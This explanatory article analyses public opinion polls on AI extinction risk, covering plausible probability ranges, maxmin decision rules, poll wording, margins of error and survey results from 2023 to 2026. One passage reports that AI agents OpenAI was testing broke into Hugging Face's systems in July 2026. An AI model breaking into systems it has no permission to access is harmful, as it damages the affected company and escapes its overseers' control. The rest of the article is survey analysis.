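# Public opinion polls on AI extinction risk and the plausible range of catastrophe probability

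## What a plausible range is and how a poll could enter it

In public opinion polls on AI extinction risk, people say whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, how much the prospect worries them or, less often, how probable they think it is. Pollsters have asked such questions regularly since 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and many people signed two open letters about the dangers of AI. Advocacy groups show the results to legislators as a sign of what voters want. The results might also be relevant to how probable a government or other decision-maker should consider the catastrophe.

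A decision-maker may use a plausible range for the probability of a catastrophe instead of a single figure. The range runs from the lowest to the highest probability they take seriously, for example from 0.1% to 10%. Polls can influence the decision through this probability only by moving one of the range's bounds.

### Why use a range at all

Nobody can estimate the probability of AI-caused extinction, meaning the death of all or nearly all humans because of AI, the way an insurer estimates the probability of a house fire, by counting houses and fires. Such an extinction has never happened, and there is no set of comparable planets to count. Symmetry doesn't help either. It justifies giving each face of a die one chance in six, but the fact that there are two outcomes here, extinction and survival, is no reason to give each a probability of one half.

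That leaves the judgement of people who know the subject, and they disagree widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, a wider outcome than extinction alone. The median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 23 percentage points. Another 661 researchers answered a version about human inability to control future AI systems, and their median answer was 10%. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave the outcome a probability of at least 10%. AI systems have improved a great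 deal since then, so the figures are better evidence of disagreement than of what researchers would answer today.

Averaging the answers and acting on 16.2% would ignore how much evidence supports that number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the problem with two coins. One is known to be fair and has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses. The other has never been tossed and may be biased in either direction. Someone who has to give a single probability of heads will probably say one half for both, although only the answer for the tested coin is based on evidence. The two cases can be distinguished by using a set of probabilities, which contains every probability assignment a person refuses to rule out. The set contains only one half for the tested coin, but everything from 0 to 1 for the untested one. The encyclopedia compares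 such a set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. For a single event, the lowest and highest probabilities in the set are the two ends of the plausible range.

Averaging can also produce an opinion that nobody holds. Suppose one expert gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both are sure the events are independent. The averaged opinion gives each event a probability of 1/2, so if the events were independent, the probability of both happening would be 1/4. But the experts' own probabilities for both happening are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18, slightly more than 1/4. The averaged opinion therefore contains a link between the events that both experts deny. A set that keeps both experts' opinions avoids this problem.

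Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference in evidence between the two coins shows up later, in how a person learns. One more toss hardly changes the estimate for the tested coin but changes the estimate for the boxed coin a lot. This is true, but it gives no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin, as many people do. The width of a range also doesn't measure ignorance. A range can be wide when there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts, as when one reliable witness says that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness says that it favours tails. Part of the disagreement about AI may well be of this kind.

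### Deciding with a range: maxmin expected utility

A range alone does not settle what to do. Maxmin expected utility is one rule for getting from the range to a decision. For each option, work out the expected utility (the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) under every probability in the set, and keep the worst result. Then pick the option whose worst result is best. The rule owes its standard form to the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. In symbols, the value of an option f is

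V(f) = min { E_P[u(f)] : P ∈ C }

where C is the set of probabilities, u is utility, and E_P is the expectation when P is the probability in use.

Gilboa and Schmeidler start from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, while the mixture in urn B is unknown. A correct bet on the colour of a ball wins $100. People tend to be indifferent between red and black within either urn, yet they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B, whatever the colour. No single probability fits these choices, because a person would have to think that red and black each have less than an even chance in urn B, and the two chances must add up to one. This preference for options with known probabilities over options with uncertain ones is called ambiguity aversion. Maxmin accounts for it. If the set for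 urn B runs from no black balls to all black balls, either bet on B is worth nothing in the worst case, while a bet on A is worth $50 on average. If the set is narrower, from 40 to 60 black balls, either bet on B is still worth only $40 in the worst case.

The main result in Gilboa and Schmeidler is that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if following this rule, and that anyone who follows the rule meets the conditions. Most of the conditions are familiar from ordinary decision theory, such as having consistent preferences between all options, but two are distinctive. The first is that if a person prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same sure outcome must not reverse the preference. The second is that if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. Somebody might accept the second condition because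 a mixture can remove ambiguity. If a fair coin toss decides whether they bet on red or black in urn B, their chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains.

Critics find the rule close to paranoid because it treats every option as though the least favourable probability in the set were the true one. The strength of this objection depends on the width of the set, since the rule leads to extreme caution if the set includes every conceivable probability and becomes less cautious as the set narrows. The theorem doesn't establish how wide the set should be, because it derives the set from a person's preferences and leaves open where those preferences should come from. Someone who wants to build a set from evidence has to choose which sources to use, and a poll is one candidate.

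### An example policy with a threshold of 1%

Suppose a government can either let AI development continue or restrict it, and extinction would lose 1,000 units of value. Restriction lowers the probability of extinction from p to p/2, but reduces value by 5 units whether or not extinction occurs. The expected value of continuing is −1,000p, and the expected value of restricting is −500p − 5. These are equal when 500p = 5, or p = 1%, and restricting is better when p is higher.

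| Probability of extinction | Continuing | Restricting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −1 | −5.5 | Continuing |
| 1% | −10 | −10 | Equal |
| 5% | −50 | −30 | Restricting |
| 10% | −100 | −55 | Restricting |

The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Both options get worse as p rises, so the worst case for each is at the upper bound of the range. Under maxmin, the government should restrict if the upper bound is above 1%, whatever the lower bound is.

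Suppose the range runs from 0.1% to 0.8%. In the worst case, continuing is worth −8 and restricting −9, so development continues. Now the government adds a source whose figure is 5%. The upper bound rises to 5%, the worst case becomes −50 for continuing and −30 for restricting, and the government restricts. Had the new source given 0.001% instead, the lower bound would have dropped and the decision would not have changed. Adding a source can raise the upper bound but never lower it, so under this procedure a poll can change the decision only if its result is alarming enough to raise that bound. Other rules for building the range, such as averaging the sources first, let a low figure lower the upper bound.

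The direction of the effect also depends on the decision rule. A more conservative government might leave the status quo only when every probability in its set favours the change, so it would restrict only if the lower bound were above 1%. An extra source can only make restriction harder to justify under this rule, because a new figure can reduce the lower bound but cannot raise it. Suppose the range runs from 2% to 10%, so both this government and a maxmin government restrict. If a poll then adds a figure of 0.5%, the conservative government no longer restricts, but the maxmin government still does because its upper bound is still 10%.

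### Three results that headlines merge

A poll must supply a probability before it can move a bound, and most polls do not. Poll headlines often conflate the share of people who are concerned about AI, the share who call extinction likely, and the probability respondents assign to it. Only the last can go into the set unchanged.

*Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, a 2023 press release from the AI Policy Institute, reports a typical poll result, that 76% of American voters believed AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The institute, a think tank that advocates AI regulation, commissioned the survey from the polling company YouGov. The 76% is a share of voters, not a probability of extinction. It also does not mean that 76% of voters thought extinction likely, since a person can believe that AI could eventually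 threaten humanity while putting the chance of extinction at one in a thousand.

The headline "76% of voters" is compatible with very different average probabilities. If each of the 76% put the probability at 0.5% and everyone else put it at zero, the average would be 0.38%, well under the threshold in the example. If each of the 76% put it at 50% instead, the average would be 38%.

Concern is even further from being a probability. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved, and they point out that a scenario may seem concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both. Their data cannot separate these reasons. A very worried respondent may think extinction improbable but reasonably find even a small chance of it intolerable. In the example policy, the 1,000 units already include that worry, so including it in p as well would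 count it twice.

The share of respondents who call extinction "likely" is somewhat closer to a probability estimate, but respondents decide for themselves how probable something must be to count as likely. One person may say "somewhat likely" where another would say 10%.

### What a margin of error covers

Pollsters question a sample, a small part of the population they want to study. Ideally, they choose it at random. In practice, some groups answer more readily than others, so pollsters use weighting. They count answers from under-represented groups more and those from over-represented groups less, until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody has measured. If people who worry about technology are more willing to take surveys about it, a sample with the right mix of ages may still include too many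 worried people.

The margin of error measures how much a poll's result might differ from the true share because of who happened to be sampled. For a random sample of 1,001 people, the size of the AI Policy Institute survey, it is about 3.1 percentage points on a share near one half, at the 95% confidence level. If a pollster drew many such samples and put the margin around each result, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true share. The institute gives a margin of 3.3 points, and weighting commonly adds a little. Applying the institute's margin to the 76% result gives a range of about 73% to 79%, which accounts only for sampling error.

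The margin of sampling error doesn't cover the effects of wording, of people declining to take part, or of answers made up on the spot. Reporting can also introduce errors, as in the institute's release, which gives the share who believe that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another. In the survey of AI researchers, only 15% of the people contacted took part. Grace and colleagues also found that the form of a question could shift answers by far more than sampling would explain. Some researchers gave the number of years until AI had a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years, while others gave the probability that this would happen within fixed periods, and their answers implied 34 years.

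Polls that do ask for a probability usually report the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean, or ordinary average, can be much higher because a few large answers pull it up. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, the same as for the researchers' answers about extinction or disempowerment.

A margin of error measures how precisely a survey estimates the average opinion. That average may be wrong, so the margin is not a plausible range either. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, the sampling margin on the researchers' mean is only about 1.2 points. It would shrink further if more researchers answered, even if they disagreed just as much.

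There are two questions about lay probabilities, the numerical estimates of people with no special knowledge of the subject. Do they carry any information about the risk? If not, do the people who would bear the risk still have a claim to have their answers counted?

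## Polls that ask how worried people are or how likely they think extinction is

In September 2026, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This includes 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* reports that the poll surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

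In a verbal poll, respondents choose between phrases such as "very concerned" or "somewhat likely" instead of giving a number. Most polls on AI extinction are verbal, but they measure different things. Some ask whether AI could end humanity (possibility), while others ask how probable that is (likelihood), how much it worries people (concern) or how serious the danger is (severity).

Quinnipiac's wording is easy to agree with because a system can potentially threaten human survival without being likely to end it. The 73% also includes people with different dangers in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

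### Other polls from autumn 2026

The news organisation Politico had people rate the size of the risk instead. Its pollster, the London research firm Public First, surveyed 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, so 63% rated it moderate or higher.

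Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". This misdescribes the answers, which were ratings of how high the risk is. Someone who rates the risk very low still accepts that AI could destroy humanity, so the share who think it could is probably higher than 63%. The share who think this is more likely than not may be much lower, perhaps not far above the 17% who chose "almost certain".

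Public First also surveyed more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, depending on the country, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none. Across all six countries, an average of 12% thought humanity would almost certainly be destroyed. Since 17% of Americans thought so, the average for the other five countries must be about 11%.

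In October, Ipsos asked Americans about several possible consequences of AI in a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or increasing economic inequality (54%). The extinction figure is close to the 37% in Politico's poll who called the risk significant or thought destruction almost certain, although the two scales use different words.

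Several other recent polls are about harm or loss of control and provide little information about views on extinction. YouGov surveyed 2,051 Americans for CBS News between 16 and 18 September, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. A model could do that without causing extinction, for example by crashing a power grid. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% said that AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

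In a November 2026 poll, the pollster Russian Field and the popular science outlet Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults online whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% called them more justified than not. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) gives the total as more than 60%, but the two figures add up to 59%.

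### YouGov's question since 2023

The best evidence on whether opinion has changed comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans the same question several times. It asks how concerned they are, "if at all", about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". The possible answers are very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, and don't know. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports that, of 20,810 adults surveyed on 3 April 2023, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%.

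Readers complained that the survey had primed people to worry. Just before the question about concern, YouGov had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether respondents supported a pause in AI development. The pause question mentioned an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April. It moved the pause question after the one about concern and dropped the one about AI's intelligence. It first asked about human extinction in general, then about AI as one of nine possible causes. The 10% of respondents who thought it impossible for AI to end the human race skipped the question about concern. The result was again 46%, so the original order had probably not inflated the figure by much.

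By 20 November 2023 the share had fallen to 43% in a YouGov survey of 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a further fall to 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults between 27 November and 3 December 2024. In mid-2025 YouGov found 43% again.

To tell whether such a change exceeds sampling error, the errors of both polls have to be combined. If their margins are m₁ and m₂, the margin on the difference between them is

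√(m₁² + m₂²)

The April 2023 survey was so large that its margin of error is only 0.7 points, while the November survey's is 2.2. The margin on the difference is therefore 2.3 points, which the 3-point fall only just exceeds. Weighting widens all of these margins, so the fall may be noise. The rise in the share who were not at all concerned, from 17% to 23%, is clearer because it is three times the margin on that difference.

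The later changes are harder to explain by chance. Between November 2023 and late 2024, concern fell by 7 points, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. It then rose by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, assuming the mid-2025 sample was also around 1,100 people. But the low point comes from a single survey, and an unusual sample in that survey could produce both the fall and the recovery.

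All of these margins are calculated for random samples, but YouGov recruits its respondents from people who have signed up to take surveys. If such people are always a few points more worried than everyone else, every wave is too high by the same amount, but the changes between waves are still correct. YouGov's trend may therefore be more reliable than the level in any one year.

### Did the events of summer 2026 raise concern?

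The September 2026 polls followed several alarming events. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the attack in August. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post about the public reaction, reports that another safety researcher soon put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic then called for slower development.

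YouGov's latest results on the question about the human race are also from September, and they show a large rise in concern among liberals only. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, the share was 44%, compared with 45% earlier. Even with only 300 liberals in each survey, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points, so sampling error can't explain the 19-point rise. If liberals make up a quarter of adults, the rise among them would add almost 5 points to the national figure.

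It is less clear that the summer's events caused this. In February and March 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI. Democrats were already more concerned than Republicans (46% to 37%), so part of the gap between liberals and conservatives on AI may predate the summer. A frightening event would also normally worry at least some conservatives.

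Quinnipiac asked a milder question both before and after the summer, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that 55% of 1,397 adults expected more harm in March, 11 points more than in April 2025. In September the figure was 53%. The margin of error on that difference is nearly 5 points, so there is no sign of a change over the summer. People could become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse.

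In September, YouGov found wider worry about AI's effects in general. *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings, and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a YouGov survey from 18 to 21 September. On extinction itself, the evidence supports a rise since 2023 that is concentrated among liberals, and the summer's news is one of several plausible causes. All the September figures come from within three weeks of the warnings, when attention was unusually high, so they may not last.

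### Older polls and the people who paid for them

Polls that ask whether extinction is "likely" give widely different results. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, SmarterArticles reports. When the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, only 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Most of that 27% did not consider AI an important issue.

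The difference is 26 points, of which sampling error explains at most about 3. Differences in the questions and samples are a more likely explanation than a halving of public fear in seven months, since no other series shows such a fall over that period. A person can imagine AI destroying humanity in the sense of ruining civilisation and still expect many people to survive, and registered voters are on average older than adults in general.

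Two polls from 2023 asked whether AI could threaten humanity rather than how likely that was. In May, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults found that 61% thought AI could threaten humanity's future and 22% disagreed. In the AI Policy Institute's poll from the previous section, 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

Of these sponsors, only the AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI regulation. Quinnipiac University runs its own poll, YouGov publishes its own series, and news organisations or magazines sponsored most of the others. News organisations have an interest in striking headlines, but they don't need the results to support a particular position.

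The AI Policy Institute hired YouGov for its poll, and its result was about 30 points higher than the 43% to 46% who were concerned when YouGov asked its own question the same year. Since YouGov ran both polls, most of the gap presumably comes from the questions, although the institute surveyed voters and YouGov surveyed adults. Agreeing that AI "could eventually pose a threat" commits a respondent to very little. A sponsor who wants a high figure can get one honestly by choosing a statement that is easy to agree with, so a poll's wording is a more useful guide to its result than who paid for it.

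| Poll | Sponsor | Date | Sample | Answer counted | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | ABC News, The Washington Post | October 2026 | US adults | "High risk" of human extinction | 33% | Likelihood |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned about human survival | 73% | Concern |
| Economist/YouGov | The Economist | 18–21 September 2026 | US adults | AI risks are "very serious" | 53% of Democrats, 29% of Republicans | Severity |
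| CBS/YouGov | CBS News | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Worried that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most | Concern |
| Politico/Public First | Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | Likelihood |
| The Argument | The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Likelihood |
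| Yahoo/YouGov | Yahoo News | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI destroys humanity | 53% | Likelihood |
| YouGov | YouGov | Mid-2025 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race | 43% | Concern |
| YouGov | YouGov | 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | Same | 36% | Concern |
| YouGov | YouGov | 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Same | 43% | Concern |
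| AI Policy Institute/YouGov | AI Policy Institute (campaigns on AI) | 2023 | 1,001 voters | AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence | 76% | Possibility |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Reuters | May 2023 | 4,415 adults | AI could threaten humanity's future | 61% | Possibility |
| YouGov | YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | At least somewhat likely that AI ends humanity | 44% | Likelihood |
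| YouGov | YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race | 46% | Concern |

### Differences by party, age and country

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more concerned about AI extinction than liberals in YouGov's series. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that year, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 saw a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. By autumn 2026 the order had reversed. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

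The partisan gap depends on which answers are counted. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. But Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of each group thought humanity's destruction almost certain. Most of the 10-point difference came from the "significant" answer, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

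One explanation for the reversal is that people take their cue from politicians they trust. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and Republicans may be less willing to express a worry that he has dismissed. Another explanation is that liberals have paid more attention to the evidence. The polls can't separate these explanations. If the first is right, it is harder to treat the answers as estimates of risk, because the national figure could move when a president changes his mind, even if nothing about AI had changed.

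In the second YouGov poll of April 2023, 60% of American adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The two groups were equally likely to be concerned about nuclear weapons and world war, so young people don't simply worry more about everything. But the age gap was about as large for asteroids and alien invasions as for AI, so special knowledge of AI is unlikely to explain it either.

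People who use AI tools often were also more concerned (63%) than people who never use them (37%). In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Age may explain some of this, because young people use AI more.

The age pattern is reversed in Russia, where 49% of people aged 18 to 29 considered fears of losing control of AI justified. The share rose with each age group, reaching 68% among people over 60. The question was about control rather than extinction, so the comparison with the United States is loose. In Politico's six-country results, which are more comparable, the share who saw at least a moderate risk varied by only 10 points.

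### Why "concerned" is not a probability

People may be concerned about extinction because it would be terrible, even if they think it improbable. The second YouGov poll of April 2023 measured both concern and perceived likelihood for the same list of causes, and the results differed. In that poll, 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely and 46% were concerned. AI therefore ranked above an act of God by concern but well below it by likelihood. Perhaps people who expect an act of God don't dread it, or see no point in worrying about something they can't prevent.

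Levels of concern also don't follow the rules of probability. Extinction by nuclear weapons can't be more probable than extinction from all causes together. Yet 66% of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, while only 43% had been concerned when YouGov asked earlier in the survey about the end of the human race in general. Concern about AI, at 46%, was also higher than concern about extinction in general. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific scenario more probable than a broader one that includes it. Naming a cause seems to make the danger easier to imagine and therefore more worrying.

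### What happens when "likely" becomes a number

A decision-maker who uses only the polls about likelihood still can't simply replace "somewhat likely" with 50%, even though the phrase suggests a probability of at least one half. The same YouGov poll shows why. In it, 70% of respondents said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 62% said this of an act of God, 44% of AI, 36% of a global inability to have children and 25% of an alien invasion. If everyone who gave this answer meant 50% and everyone else meant zero, the average probabilities would be 35%, 31%, 22%, 18% and 12.5%, respectively.

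These add up to 118.5%. Humanity can end only once, so the probabilities of separate final causes can't add up to more than 100%. The total exceeds that even though it leaves out pandemics, climate change, asteroids and world war, which overlaps with nuclear weapons, and counts every "very likely" as only 50% and every other answer as zero. At least some respondents must either mean much less than 50% by "somewhat likely" or hold contradictory beliefs. Perhaps many of them use the phrase for anything they can't rule out, which would also help explain why a quarter of respondents chose it for an alien invasion.

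Answers also depend on the period in question. In the same poll, 18% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, and 51% thought so for the next thousand years. Politico's poll was about AI destroying humanity "one day", with no time limit. A respondent could think that almost certain and still see little danger in the next fifty years, the period that most policies can affect.

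The average probability implied by Politico's poll can depend heavily on the numbers assigned to its answers. If "almost certain" means 95%, a significant risk 50% and a moderate one 20%, and everyone else is counted as 1%, the average is about 32%. If the phrases mean 90%, 10% and 0.5%, and everyone else is counted as zero, it is about 17%. Nothing in the poll favours either set of numbers, since plenty of people would call a 10% chance of human extinction a significant risk, and some would call a 0.5% chance moderate.

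The median shifts even more. The median respondent chose "moderate", so the median is 20% under the first translation and 0.5% under the second. In the previous section's example policy, a maxmin government with a range of 0.1% to 0.8% restricts AI once the upper bound passes 1%. Extending its range to include the poll's median would make the government restrict AI under the first translation but not under the second.

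The average stays above the 1% threshold in both cases, but in the second translation almost nine tenths of it comes from the 17% of respondents who said "almost certain". That average therefore depends on whether they meant their answer literally. Some may have meant 90%, while others may have picked the strongest answer to show alarm. If half of them would have said 5% when asked for a number, the average would drop from 17% to about 10%.

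## Polls that ask for a numerical probability

Numerical answers avoid the ambiguity of phrases such as "somewhat likely". Only a few surveys have asked members of the public how probable an AI disaster is, and they differ in the type of disaster and the time period they cover. Two of them asked for the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answers were 2% and 15%. When the organisers of one of these surveys later asked for odds instead, the median was 1 in 30 million.

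### A smaller disaster by 2050

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events and how accurately they do so. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, about a month before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

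In that wave, respondents estimated the probability that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives median answers of 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

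An event of this size is far smaller than extinction. AI-caused extinction before 2050 would also count as such an event, so a consistent person can't consider extinction more likely than the event. But this only implies that the median member of the public, if consistent, puts the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2050 at 35% or less, which rules out very little.

LEAP also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

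| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row assumes one scenario, so the experts' overall probability also depends on how likely they think each scenario is. With rapid progress, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median was about two thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress.

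### Percentages for extinction

In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked American adults how likely it was, as a percentage, that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* reports a median answer of 15%, a mean of 26% and a most common answer of around 1%. The organisation also estimated that 13% of adults would answer zero.

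These figures imply that a large minority gave very high answers. The lower half of the answers average at most 15%, so the upper half must average at least 37% for the overall mean to reach 26%. If the lower half averages 4%, which is plausible because so many people said zero or 1%, the upper half averages 48%.

In a survey with verbal answer options the same year, 46% of Rethink Priorities' respondents said it was "not at all likely" that AI would cause extinction within the next 50 years. The numerical question covers about 25 more years, which could explain part of the difference. But some people who would dismiss the risk in words probably still write down 5% or 10% when asked for a percentage.

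An earlier study, *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, asked 395 people in the United States to estimate the probability of human extinction from any cause. They answered through MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The median estimates were 1% within the next 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500, and respondents were fairly confident in their answers.

These medians imply an odd pattern of risk. If humanity has a 1% chance of dying out in the first 50 years and a 5% chance over 100 years, the chance in the second 50 years, given survival until then, is about 4%. To reach 20% over 500 years, the chance must then fall to about 2% in each later 50-year period. Someone could believe this if, for example, they expected dangerous technologies to arrive in the second half of the century and safety to improve afterwards. It seems more likely that people chose round numbers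 that grew with the length of the period. The medians may also come from different people, so the pattern may not reflect anyone's view.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher figure from surveys of people who attended a Harvard University event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, the median among 89 attendees was a 70% probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. The attendees were not a sample of the public, and people who go to a talk about such a book are unusually interested in the danger. The question also covered only the case where nobody restrains AI development, and it counted disempowerment as well as extinction.

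### The public survey beside the 2022 forecasting tournament

The most informative survey accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, discussed their forecasts in several stages and could revise them. The tournament defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000 people.

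The institute asked 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, some of the same questions. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All three groups answered in percentages.

| Median answer | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | AI-caused extinction by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5% | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
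| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Experts (AI experts for the AI questions) | 6% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For both kinds of extinction by 2100, the public's median falls between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Ezra Karger, an economist at the institute who helped run the tournament, recalls in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that he wondered whether the organizers had learned anything from the experts that they could not have learned from people on the internet.

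The two specialist groups also disagreed about catastrophes that would kill more than 10% of humanity. AI experts put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, while superforecasters put it at 2%. For catastrophes from any cause, the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in months of debate, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

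The medians also hide large differences within each group. The highest superforecaster estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. A public median that falls between two specialist medians is therefore weak evidence that the public is right, since a very wide range of figures would agree with some specialists.

The public's 2% for AI is also far below the 15% that Rethink Priorities found, even though both surveys asked about extinction by 2100. The institute surveyed graduates before the release of ChatGPT, while Rethink Priorities surveyed American adults in general after it. The institute's respondents also estimated extinction from other causes, which may have reminded them that AI is only one danger among several. The surveys differ in too many ways to tell how much each one contributed to the gap.

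### The same people answer in odds

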